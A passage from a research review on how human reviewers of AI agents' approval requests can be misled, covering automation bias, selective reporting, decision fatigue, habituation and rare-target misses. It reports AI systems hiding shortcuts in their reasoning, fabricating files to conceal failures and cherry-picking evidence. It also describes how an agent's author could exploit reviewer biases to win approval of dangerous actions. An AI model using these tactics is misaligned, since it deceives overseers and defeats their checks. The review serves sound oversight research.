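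Study 2 gave people more time and access to outside sources. The 106 participants were freelancers who had passed a short trial of the task. Over several weeks, they answered 48 questions on similar subjects, for $17.50 each. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

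Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This was still true in a second wave of 39 people, who could earn another $15 for every correct answer. Final accuracy was 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, so 20 minutes of paid research per question did no better than accepting every answer unread. Experts judged only about 40% of the research questions likely to help a non-expert.

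Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, in which people treated support for any claim in GPT-4's reasoning as support for its conclusion. This is reasonable, because informative research should on average lower confidence in a wrong answer. But the web may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, a large group would have to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, and the study had only ten such people. Their scores averaged 73% and ranged from 50% to 90%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two scored lower than almost everyone.

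An approval procedure that lets the reviewer investigate may have the same weakness. If she reads the agent's report first, she may check only the claims it contains, find that they are true, and miss the important fact it left out. Grigorev could have confirmed that Terraform had created the duplicates and felt safer as a result.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the original success may have come from participants relying on their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't require them to spot a bad argument.

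### Omission by AI systems

AI systems don't reliably disclose what counts against them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so someone reading only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

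Google now cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same could happen to approval requests if a developer trains an agent on reviewers' refusals. A refusal after an honest warning penalises both the action and the warning, and the agent can avoid the penalty by dropping the warning. The episode doesn't show that this has happened to any deployed agent. It concerns reasoning written during training and includes no measurement of whether the omissions misled a reader.

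Tests of agents' reports to users provide more direct evidence. The cases in which agents substituted a source or fabricated a file come from research on what Mitchell and colleagues call "agentic upward deception", where an agent hides a failure from the person it reports to. Some of the agents also presented unsupported results. Fabricating a file goes beyond omission, but it also hides the fact that the task failed. Mitchell and colleagues give no rates, so their account shows that agents can do this, but not how often they do.

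One proposed way to measure omissions in an agent's reports is to give it a task it can't complete, such as summarising a file the tester has deleted, and check whether it reports the failure. The tester can also compare the agent's account of ordinary tasks with the raw log of its actions. The most useful figure would be the share of approval requests that omit a fact that should lead to refusal under the organisation's own rules. A company could calculate this from its logs without involving any reviewers.

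Training a language model on human ratings can teach it to argue selectively, even if nobody asks it to. In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from human evaluators working under a time limit. The models became more convincing but were not correct more often, and people accepted wrong answers more often. On reading-comprehension questions, the models learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. These models were small by today's standards and are long out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current agents do this.

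### Why audits miss selective explanations

An organisation can find it hard to catch selective reports by auditing a sample afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) shows this difficulty for counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed an automated decision.

In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender rejects Alice's loan application and tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have succeeded if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change as few details as possible, so it should have told her about gender. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher under the provider's real rule for choosing among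 them.

An auditor sees only the rule that the provider states, and the provider can choose that rule after looking at all the explanations. Hinns and colleagues tested this on a standard dataset about people's incomes, with a provider that secretly avoided any explanation involving sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's actual details, checking ten cases was enough to expose it. When it claimed to choose the explanation that changed the fewest details, an audit found no problems in the first ten cases and eight in 100. Many explanations changed the same number of details, so the provider could usually find one that avoided those attributes and fit the stated rule equally well.

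If 8% of cases reveal a provider's cherry-picking, an auditor who checks ten random cases has about a 43% chance of seeing none of them. The auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Checking that many is practical when the provider cherry-picks consistently, but it won't catch a single curated request.

Quality scores don't reliably reveal cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs of the explanation software, whose output varies by chance, with the secret restriction applied to one run in each pair. In 25 pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer details on average and so looked better. Auditors can prove that a provider cherry-picked by finding one better alternative, but to rule it out they must examine every alternative, including those the provider never disclosed.

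For these reasons, Hinns and colleagues recommend standard procedures and reproducible explanations over trying to detect selection afterwards. An organisation could apply this to agents by deciding what a report must contain before the agent starts work. Requiring the agent to list every test with its result would have immediately shown that the three passes were picked. If the rule covered only "relevant" tests, the agent could still choose which ones to report.

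### Showing the evidence

Reviewers could also see the evidence behind a report instead of relying on the agent's account of it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied this in fact-checking. Each of the 208 online participants saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict of true or false and the system's stated certainty. They could click to open two documents on which the verdict was based. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

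Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. If "do more research" counts as a refusal, they caught 64% of the wrong verdicts and refused 27% of the right ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.0. They could therefore tell right verdicts from wrong ones to a useful extent.

Because every group had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents contributed. Participants may have judged the verdicts partly from the certainty scores or from what they already knew. There are signs that the documents mattered, though. Participants named them as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to evidence on other websites.

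Written explanations made people check less thoroughly. Without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that read explanations. The groups didn't differ reliably in how much they relied on wrong verdicts, so reading less did no measurable harm here. It could do more harm with a curated report, because the explanation would leave out facts that the documents contain. People who trusted the system more also tended to use the documents less.

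The question on the screen also affected what people paid attention to. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and some read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI system. To study reliance on the system, the researchers instead asked whether to use its verdict, and added the time limit. Two further trials suggested that these changes moved attention towards the system. The question in an approval request is also whether to accept someone else's proposal. Asking "What will this command change?" might lead the reviewer to check the evidence first, though no one has tested this on approvals.

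Showing evidence helps only if the report's author didn't select it. Warren and colleagues chose the documents themselves and told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable. They left out the names of the sources, and some participants then took statistics, which an author can easily add, as a sign of credibility. The evidence on an approval screen should come from the system that will carry out the action. For instance, the screen could show the exact action instead of a summary.

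### Is selective presentation exploitable?

Whoever writes a report can choose which facts to include without special access or skill. The senders in the disclosure game could predict how readers would respond. In Study 1 by Recchia and colleagues, people moved further towards the AI model's answer when they hadn't first read an argument for each side. This finding is therefore graded "measured on other AI advice".

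Some evidence also comes from actual approval decisions, but it concerns missing information more than bias. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers missed more malicious requests when the prompt left out the user's restriction and the combined effect of the agent's steps. They may not have known that anything was missing, so this result doesn't show that they failed to allow for the omission. The best evidence for that failure comes from legal disputes and disclosure games, so the bias is graded "measured only in other settings".

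Choosing what to include in a report can sway a reviewer's decision either way, but an author who wants approval will leave out the risks. Reviewers could counter this by being suspicious of what a report doesn't mention. Repeated feedback seems to strengthen that suspicion, but few reviewers get such feedback.

It is less certain whether the bias persists in trained people who have something at stake. The mechanics were trained, but they were filling in a diagram and had nothing to lose. The freelancers could earn a bonus but had no expertise in the subjects. Nobody has tested trained people with something at stake on an agent's report. Training may help an engineer with familiar actions, because she knows what a complete report should contain, but help much less with actions she has never seen.

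A company could measure this bias in its own reviewers by planting actions for them to approve or reject. It would show two groups the same three passing test results, but tell one group that the agent ran only those three tests and the other that it ran ten. If reviewers allow for selection, the second group should approve far less often. If the two groups approve at nearly the same rate, telling reviewers that a report is selective is not enough to protect them. In the meantime, it is best to treat selective presentation as exploitable, because there is good evidence that it works on ordinary readers, though the evidence about experts is thinner.

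## Decision fatigue: does judgement worsen with each decision?

Decision fatigue would depend on how many decisions a reviewer has already made, unlike anchoring, automation bias and selective presentation, which all work through the content of a report. If the effect is real, an author could exploit it without writing anything misleading, by sending a hundred harmless requests before the one that matters to them.

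Decision fatigue is the disputed claim that making many decisions in itself makes later ones worse. It holds that deciding tires people, apart from any effect of long hours, poor sleep or boredom, and that their decisions get measurably worse within a working day. Habituation and the tendency to miss rare targets are different effects, and either could make a reviewer's judgement worse over a session even if deciding did not tire her.

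### The theory that self-control runs out

The claim that judgement worsens with each decision grew out of the strength model of self-control, associated with the psychologist Roy Baumeister. In this model, self-control draws on a limited resource, like the strength of a muscle. Resisting temptation, concentrating and choosing all use up this resource, and rest restores it. Psychologists call the depleted state ego depletion. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) describes two findings that seemed to extend the model to decisions. People who had made a series of choices between consumer goods tolerated less pain afterwards, and German car buyers accepted the manufacturer's default options more often as they worked through a long list of choices.

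*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) cites a preregistered replication in which 23 laboratories tested the depletion model on 2,142 participants and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. At that size, a depleted person would do worse than a rested one about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if depletion had no effect. A 2013 meta-analysis that corrected for publication bias had already put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25, although a less robust correction gave a medium-sized effect. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) also acknowledges that preregistered tests failed to reproduce the effect, and notes that newer versions of the theory attribute it to shifts in motivation and attention instead of a drained resource.

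These failures remove the main theoretical reason to expect decision fatigue. It could still occur, because a laboratory task may tire people much less than a day of real decisions. Testing that possibility requires evidence from people at work.

### Parole rulings in Israel

The most famous evidence is Danziger and colleagues' study of parole hearings. It covers 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days. The judges had about 22 years of experience on average, heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

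Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated rulings had depleted the judges, who then fell back on the status quo and kept the prisoner in jail. When they analysed the number of cases and the minutes elapsed together, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This is consistent with decision fatigue, but the two measures were so closely correlated that the analysis can't separate their effects well. The researchers also didn't measure the judges' mental state, and couldn't tell whether food or rest accounted for the recovery.

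The effect is suspiciously large. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. According to an essay in Nautilus, no psychological mechanism could produce an effect that large, and psychologists should stop citing the study.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard raised a more specific objection in 2011, after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole no matter when a judge heard their case. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether a prisoner had a lawyer. As Glöckner points out, they did not report whether it remained as large.

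Glöckner then showed that sensible scheduling could produce much of the pattern. He simulated a judge who decides every case correctly, hears cases in random order and has about an hour per session. This judge never starts a case that looks too long for the time left. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took longer in the real data, 7.4 minutes on average compared with 5.2 for refusals. With five minutes left in the simulation, only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, but 46% of the unfavourable ones would. Since 36% of all cases deserved a favourable ruling, the share among those that still fit is

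(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

The approval rate therefore falls towards the break even though the judge's standards never change. She then hears the long cases she put off at the start of the next session, so the rate also jumps after the break.

The simulation also has weaknesses. Its sessions start at about 45% approval, compared with about 65% for the real judges, and it doesn't easily account for their leniency first thing in the morning. It also assumes that someone can guess roughly how long the next case will take, while Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Without that foresight, the simulated drop shrank to about 15 percentage points, and the remaining drop came largely from the original analysis leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session. Glöckner estimates that scheduling explains a drop of 15 to 45 points, which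 leaves room for some real effect.

Newer data from the same parole system show a weaker pattern. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 rulings without excluding the cases at the end of each session. Approval fell from about 60% to about 30%. The decline did not depend on whether prisoners had lawyers, and there was little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. The researchers do not claim to know the cause, and they mention hunger and mood as well as mental fatigue. They also cite a study of asylum judges that found the opposite trend, with earlier applicants less likely to succeed.

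How often judges said no probably does change over a session in these hearings, by perhaps half as much as the famous figure suggests. The rulings can't show whether the judges' decisions got worse, because nobody knew which prisoners deserved release. The judges' criterion could have shifted with no loss of sensitivity.

### Nurses on a Swedish telephone line

A good test of decision fatigue compares people who have made different numbers of decisions but face the same cases at the same time of day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found these conditions at 1177, Sweden's medical advice line. Nurses there rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". The study was a Registered Report, so the journal reviewed and accepted the hypotheses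 and the analysis before the researchers had access to the data. They had developed their methods on an earlier set of about 203,000 calls. The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

The line assigns incoming calls in an almost random order, so nobody can steer difficult callers to a fresh nurse. Morning and afternoon shifts overlap between about 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. During the overlap, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls on average, while the afternoon nurses had worked just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups drew from the same pool of callers, and the same nurses work both shifts on different days. Andersson and colleagues also compared calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, using only busy stretches with at least five calls on each side of the break.

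They tested two predictions. The first was that a tired nurse would more often give her own most common rating for that type of complaint, because a habitual answer takes less thought. The second was that she would give higher ratings on average, because sending a doubtful case to a doctor is safer than asking more questions.

| Comparison | Outcome | Effect of being more tired (95% interval) | Support for no effect |
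|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift v. start | Nurse's usual rating | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 to 1 |
| End of shift v. start | Urgency | 0.05 standard deviations (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 to 1 |
| Before break v. after | Nurse's usual rating | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 to 1 |
| Before break v. after | Urgency | −0.04 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 to 1 |

The last column gives Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 22 means the data were 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. All four tests favoured no effect by a factor of at least 22. Before breaks, the estimated effects were in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

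The Bayes factors overstate the evidence against an effect. They depend on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts, and the researchers specified a very wide range, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten. On an urgency scale from 0 to 4, more than two-thirds of that distribution lies beyond the largest possible effect. When the true effect is small, a hypothesis that predicts such large effects will fit the data much worse than "no effect". The rival hypothesis could instead have predicted effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, the size the study was designed to detect. By a rough recalculation, the Bayes factor for urgency at the end of a shift would then change from 22 to 1 against an effect to about 1.4 to 1 in favour, which is practically no evidence either way.

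The intervals support the conclusion better. The researchers had set their target effect at 0.2, half the effect in an earlier study of surgeons, who scheduled operations for about 40% of their first patients and 20% of their last. The largest plausible effect on the nurses' urgency ratings was about 0.1, half the target, so six hours of demanding calls changed those ratings very little, if at all.

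The same data also contained a pattern that looks like decision fatigue but almost disappeared when tired and fresh nurses took calls at the same hour. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. People who call at midnight have different problems from those who call in the morning, and ordinary clinics are closed. Andersson and colleagues write that they could easily have used this pattern to argue for decision fatigue in good faith.

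Andersson and colleagues don't rule out a weaker effect, or one that appears only in some kinds of work. The nurses used a symptom-based decision support system, which may have kept their ratings steady. The researchers inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so some "breaks" may have been paperwork, and they didn't ask the nurses how tired they felt. Pace also matters when applying the result to approvals, since the morning nurses had made about 26 decisions in 6.5 hours, and a person supervising a coding agent can answer that many prompts in an hour. As with the parole data, there is no record of which decisions were correct, so the study shows that fatigue didn't change what the nurses decided but doesn't show whether it affected their accuracy.

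### Patterns over the working day

Many other studies do report changes over a working day. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, examined 262,456 consultations by 2,909 Australian doctors. They predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that patients ask for and that take effort to refuse, and fewer of the preventive drugs that patients need persuading to take. The table shows how the odds of a prescription changed after a doctor had seen 15 more patients, roughly the average number of consultations recorded in a day.

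| Drug | Prediction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | More | 1.09 |
| Opioids | More | No significant change |
| Benzodiazepines (sedatives) | More | 0.94 |
| Statins (for cholesterol) | Fewer | 0.79 |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Fewer | 0.75 |

Three of the five predictions held, and the same three held again in data from 2000 to 2003. The changes are modest. Starting from the average rates, antibiotic prescriptions would rise from 12.1% of consultations to about 13.0%, and statin prescriptions would fall from 3.6% to about 2.9%.

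A larger study of Israeli military clinics had different results. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) tracked two million consultations by hour of the day. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of consultations at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m. Exemptions from duties fell during the morning, rose after lunch and fell again. Referrals to emergency departments rose towards midday, dropped after lunch and rose again at the end of the day. Gutman and colleagues interpret these trends as signs of decision fatigue. But there was no consistent trend in antibiotics for colds and similar infections or in X-rays for back pain, two outcomes they had chosen because earlier research suggested that decision fatigue affects them.

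Differences between the patients who come at different hours could explain much of this. Suppose a doctor who never tires gives antibiotics to 40% of patients with chest infections and 5% of everyone else. If 10% of her morning patients have chest infections, she prescribes antibiotics to 8.5% of them all. If the share with chest infections rises to 25% in the afternoon, because people come in after work, she prescribes to nearly 14%. Maier and colleagues list adjustments for patients' age and sex, among other things, but not for the reason for the visit. Soldiers who feel too ill to work have a reason to see a doctor first thing in the morning, which may fully explain the trend in sick leave. A larger sample or a second batch of data would not solve this problem, because the same kinds of patients come at the same hours every year.

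Comparing early and late decisions can mislead in other ways. Doctors who see forty patients in a day probably work differently from those who see ten, so differences between the first and fortieth patients' care may not be due to fatigue alone. In finance, a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts found that analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. This is one of the few results about accuracy, so it bears more directly on whether judgement worsens. But the study also found that analysts cover the important companies first, so their later forecasts are about different companies.

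Researchers can also choose whether to measure fatigue by the hour, the number of cases or the time since a break, and which decisions to check for its effects. With three measures of fatigue, five outcomes and no real effect, the chance that at least one of the 15 tests reaches significance at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, if the tests are independent. Researchers can also attribute a change in either direction to fatigue. If the military doctors had granted more sick leave late in the day, someone could have said that they were too tired to argue with patients. Andersson and colleagues regard this flexibility as the main weakness of the literature, and few researchers have limited it by registering their plans in advance.

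Choudhury and Saravanan's review doesn't settle whether judgement worsens with each decision. They narrowed 1,027 articles to 23 and sorted the findings into ten causes and four main effects of decision fatigue, but did not pool the results to estimate the size of the effect. They judged the articles' quality with a checklist for qualitative research, which covers, for example, whether an article adequately represents participants' voices. Such a checklist is little help in judging whether patient mix explains a trend across a million appointments. They mention the Swedish result as a reason to study when decision fatigue occurs, not as a reason to doubt that it does. One of the studies they include, of 39,157 court decisions on pretrial release, found only small and inconsistent effects.

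Researchers found almost no effect of fatigue when they separated it most carefully from the time of day. In other studies, decisions did change over the day, but those trends are weak evidence that making decisions caused the change.

### Which answer is the easy one

Decision fatigue, even if real, would not always help someone who wants a bad action approved. In the parole hearings, refusing was easier than ruling for the prisoner. Refusals took two minutes less, and their written verdicts were 47 words long compared with 90. Nearly half of the refusals only postponed the decision. If reviewers of AI agents behaved like these judges, they would block more actions as a long session went on, and an attacker would do better to request approval early.

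Andersson and colleagues use an economic theory, rational inattention, that makes the direction easier to predict. It treats attention as a cost that people weigh against the benefit of a better decision. As attention gets more expensive, people gather less information and rely more on what they usually do. In a simple version for approvals, the chance that a reviewer refuses a dangerous request is

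*q* × e^(*v*/*k*) / (*q* × e^(*v*/*k*) + 1 − *q*),

where *q* is the share of all requests she usually refuses, *v* is how much better it is to refuse this one, and *k* is the cost of attention. Fatigue would raise *k*.

Suppose a reviewer refuses 3% of requests, about the rate in Claude Code. If *v* is 5 and *k* is 1, she catches 82% of dangerous requests. If fatigue doubles *k* to 2, she catches only 27%. As *k* keeps rising, her catch rate approaches 3%, because she increasingly treats a dangerous request like any other. (This example holds *q* fixed, although in the full theory her habits would adjust as well.) By the same logic, a parole judge who refuses 64% of requests would drift towards refusal.

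An attacker would therefore benefit from fatigue wherever reviewers approve by habit, as they do on most approval screens. Approving also lets the work continue, while refusing leaves the reviewer to decide what the agent should do instead. A company can make refusal as quick as approval, but it can't easily change the habit, because nearly all requests deserve approval.

This is only a prediction of what fatigue would do. The data on nurses' usual ratings tested the same theory directly, and the nurses relied on those ratings no more at the end of a shift than at the start.

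### What can justify breaks and shift limits

Andersson and colleagues conclude that general worries about decision fatigue should have little influence on policy unless there is evidence from the organisation concerned. They add that employers may have other good reasons to limit fatigue, such as workers' welfare. Boredom and low motivation may also need attention. Lack of sleep is a separate problem, with some evidence of its own. Meier and colleagues cite a study in which judges ruled more harshly when the change to daylight saving time had left them short of sleep. Someone who approves an agent's changes to live servers at 3 a.m. may need relief even if the number of decisions she has made doesn't affect her judgement.

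A company can also justify breaks with its own catch rates. To test whether long sessions matter, it could copy the Swedish design by staggering reviewers' start times and assigning requests at random from one queue. Planted actions would then reach tired and fresh reviewers at the same hour, and unlike the nurses' calls, they would have known right answers. If catch rates fall during a shift, shortening it is reasonable whatever the cause. But breaks would do little for reviewers who miss dangerous actions because they rarely see any, so the company should still check that catch rates recover after a break.

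Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects to the frequent use of the parole study to support AI in law. A company that wants to replace its reviewers with an automated check needs to compare the two on the same requests, as Anthropic did, rather than rely on the parole study.

### Grading the evidence

Someone who controls an agent can easily make a reviewer's session longer by splitting a task into many small requests or holding back the dangerous one until late in the day. It has not been proven that the extra decisions would weaken her judgement. If they did, she would lean towards approving on most current screens, but not on one where refusing is easier.

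There is unusually direct evidence on whether decision fatigue affects trained people with something at stake, and most of it is discouraging for an attacker. The Swedish nurses were specialists making real decisions about patients, and the researchers found no effect of the size they were looking for. The parole judges were also experienced, and their rulings changed over a session, but nobody has shown that fatigue was the reason.

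Decision fatigue is graded "disputed" and should not count as exploitable on current evidence. The catch rate in Anthropic's experiment fell from 17% to 5%, but habituation, the rarity of danger or a difference between fast and slow testers could each explain the fall.

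## Why reviewers miss more in long sessions

Catch rates can fall during a session, as they did in Anthropic's experiment, even if making decisions doesn't tire anyone. Three other causes have better support than decision fatigue:

- Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence.
- The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare.
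- The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection as someone keeps watch for longer.

These causes usually occur together. By her hundredth prompt, a reviewer has seen 99 similar screens, has learned that danger is rare, and may have been at her desk for two hours. But each cause depends on something different, so each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | What should lower the catch rate | What should restore it |
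|---|---|---|
| Habituation | More prompts that look alike | A prompt that looks different, or time away from prompts |
| Prevalence effect | A smaller share of dangerous requests | A larger share, real or planted |
| Vigilance decrement | More time on watch without a break | Rest |

### Habituation to repeated warnings

Browser warnings resemble approval prompts because both interrupt people who want to get on with something else. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded responses to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The share that people clicked through ranged from 7% for Firefox's malware warnings to 70% for Chrome's warnings about security certificates, which are meant to prove a website's identity. People heeded most warnings of every other type, so they don't ignore warnings as a rule.

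Chrome's certificate warnings covered three main problems, and people dismissed the commonest one most often and most quickly.

| Problem with the certificate | Share of certificate warnings | Clicked through | About half of users responded within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56% | 82% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name doesn't match the site | 25% | 63% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 18% | 57% | 2.7 seconds |

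Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would users correctly dismissing false alarms they have seen many times. Chrome did not save a user's decision to accept a warning, so a harmless site with an untrusted certificate triggered the same warning on every visit. Following the same people over time while the danger stays constant gives better evidence of habituation.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on habituation to computer warnings. In the first, 15 people from an American university lay in a brain scanner for half an hour a day, five days in a row, and rated the severity of warnings while a camera tracked their eyes. Twenty warnings looked the same every time, and another 20 changed, for example by turning red or jiggling. To separate habituation from tiredness, the researchers also mixed in new pictures of ordinary software.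 Tiredness should weaken the response to new and repeated pictures alike, while habituation should weaken only the response to repeated ones.

Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as warnings recurred, and people looked at fewer points on the screen. With each repetition within a day, people made about 0.31 fewer glances at an unchanging warning and 0.20 fewer at a changing one, out of roughly eight or nine. A night without warnings reversed only around half of the day's decline, so the average fell from 9.1 glances per picture on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth.

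People need less time to recognise something familiar, so fewer glances don't necessarily mean worse decisions. Vance and colleagues therefore measured what people did in their second experiment. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps on their own phones each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Students had to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or to record sound at any time. They had passed a quiz on these four, so they knew which apps to reject.

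Among the 102 students who took part for long enough, both groups started by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who saw an unchanging warning rejected 55%, while those whose warning kept changing its appearance rejected 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each further unchanging warning multiplied the odds of a rejection by about 0.97. Over the roughly 71 warnings each student saw, this would reduce the odds from 8 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1.

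This is the best evidence that habituation can lower a catch rate, because the other two causes don't explain the result well. More than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, so danger wasn't rare, and students saw only about five warnings a day, so they weren't keeping watch for long. But they may have lost interest in the study, or learned that installing a risky app had no bad consequences. Vance and colleagues also don't report how often students rejected safe apps, so the fall in the catch rate could reflect lower sensitivity, a higher criterion or both. And three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes as well.

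Habituation can also develop within minutes. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which online workers dismissed a rapid series of identical messages. When the text changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. An approval screen creates similar conditions if the layout never changes and the only sign of danger is a few words in the command.

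### Rare targets

Most research on the prevalence effect uses visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects and say whether it is there. In an early experiment by Wolfe and others, people searching images of baggage missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

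*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised people's criterion by 1.80 standard deviations, which means the average person is more reluctant to report a rare target than about 96% of people are to report a common one. Sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller, since small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

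Some reluctance is sensible. Let *π* be the share of requests that are dangerous and *K* the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one miss. The criterion that minimises the total harm is

*c* = ln[(1 − *π*) / (*πK*)] / *d′*.

A reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad has a *K* of 1. If half of the requests are dangerous, her best criterion is 0 and she catches 84% of them. If one in 100 is dangerous, her best criterion rises to 2.3 and she catches only 10%, which is the right policy if she only wants to minimize mistakes. But if a miss does as much harm as 99 false alarms, her best criterion returns to 0. The prevalence effect is therefore a bias when a reviewer adjusts for how rare dangerous requests are but gives too little weight to the harm they would do.

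Trained people are susceptible too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common. The settings may have differed in other ways, but Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

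A particular kind of danger can be rare even when dangerous requests are common overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. If players missed them because they were rare, a reviewer who regularly catches risky deletions could still miss the first request that sends customer data to a stranger.

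The laboratory results may overstate the problem for approvals because participants in many experiments learn after every answer whether they were right, while reviewers of AI agents seldom do. This feedback constantly reminds participants that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that it was associated with about a one standard deviation larger criterion shift, which is a change in how willing people are to report a target. In two recent experiments they cite, on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they received feedback.

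But people can also miss rare targets more often than common ones when they get no feedback. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 participants searched for a letter T among Ls without feedback. They missed a larger share of the Ts when 10% of the displays contained one than when 50% did. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect.

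If that is right, rare targets are missed largely because searching for them is dull, and the prevalence effect and lapses of attention are less distinct than the table of causes suggests. The researchers randomly assigned people to rare or common targets, but they could not randomly assign mind wandering. People may also have reported mind wandering more readily after searches they knew they had done badly.

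### Adding targets

If rarity causes misses, making targets more common should reduce misses. Airport security can already do this with threat image projection, which inserts fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners afterwards. Its main purpose is to train screeners and monitor their performance, much as planted actions measure a reviewer's catch rate.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra targets also help people find the real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. In another block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. For about half of the students, every added display contained a T and the displays were scattered through the block, raising the overall share with a T from 10% to 25%.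 The other students saw the added displays in one batch, and half of those displays contained a T. Both versions helped students find more of the Ts outside the added displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

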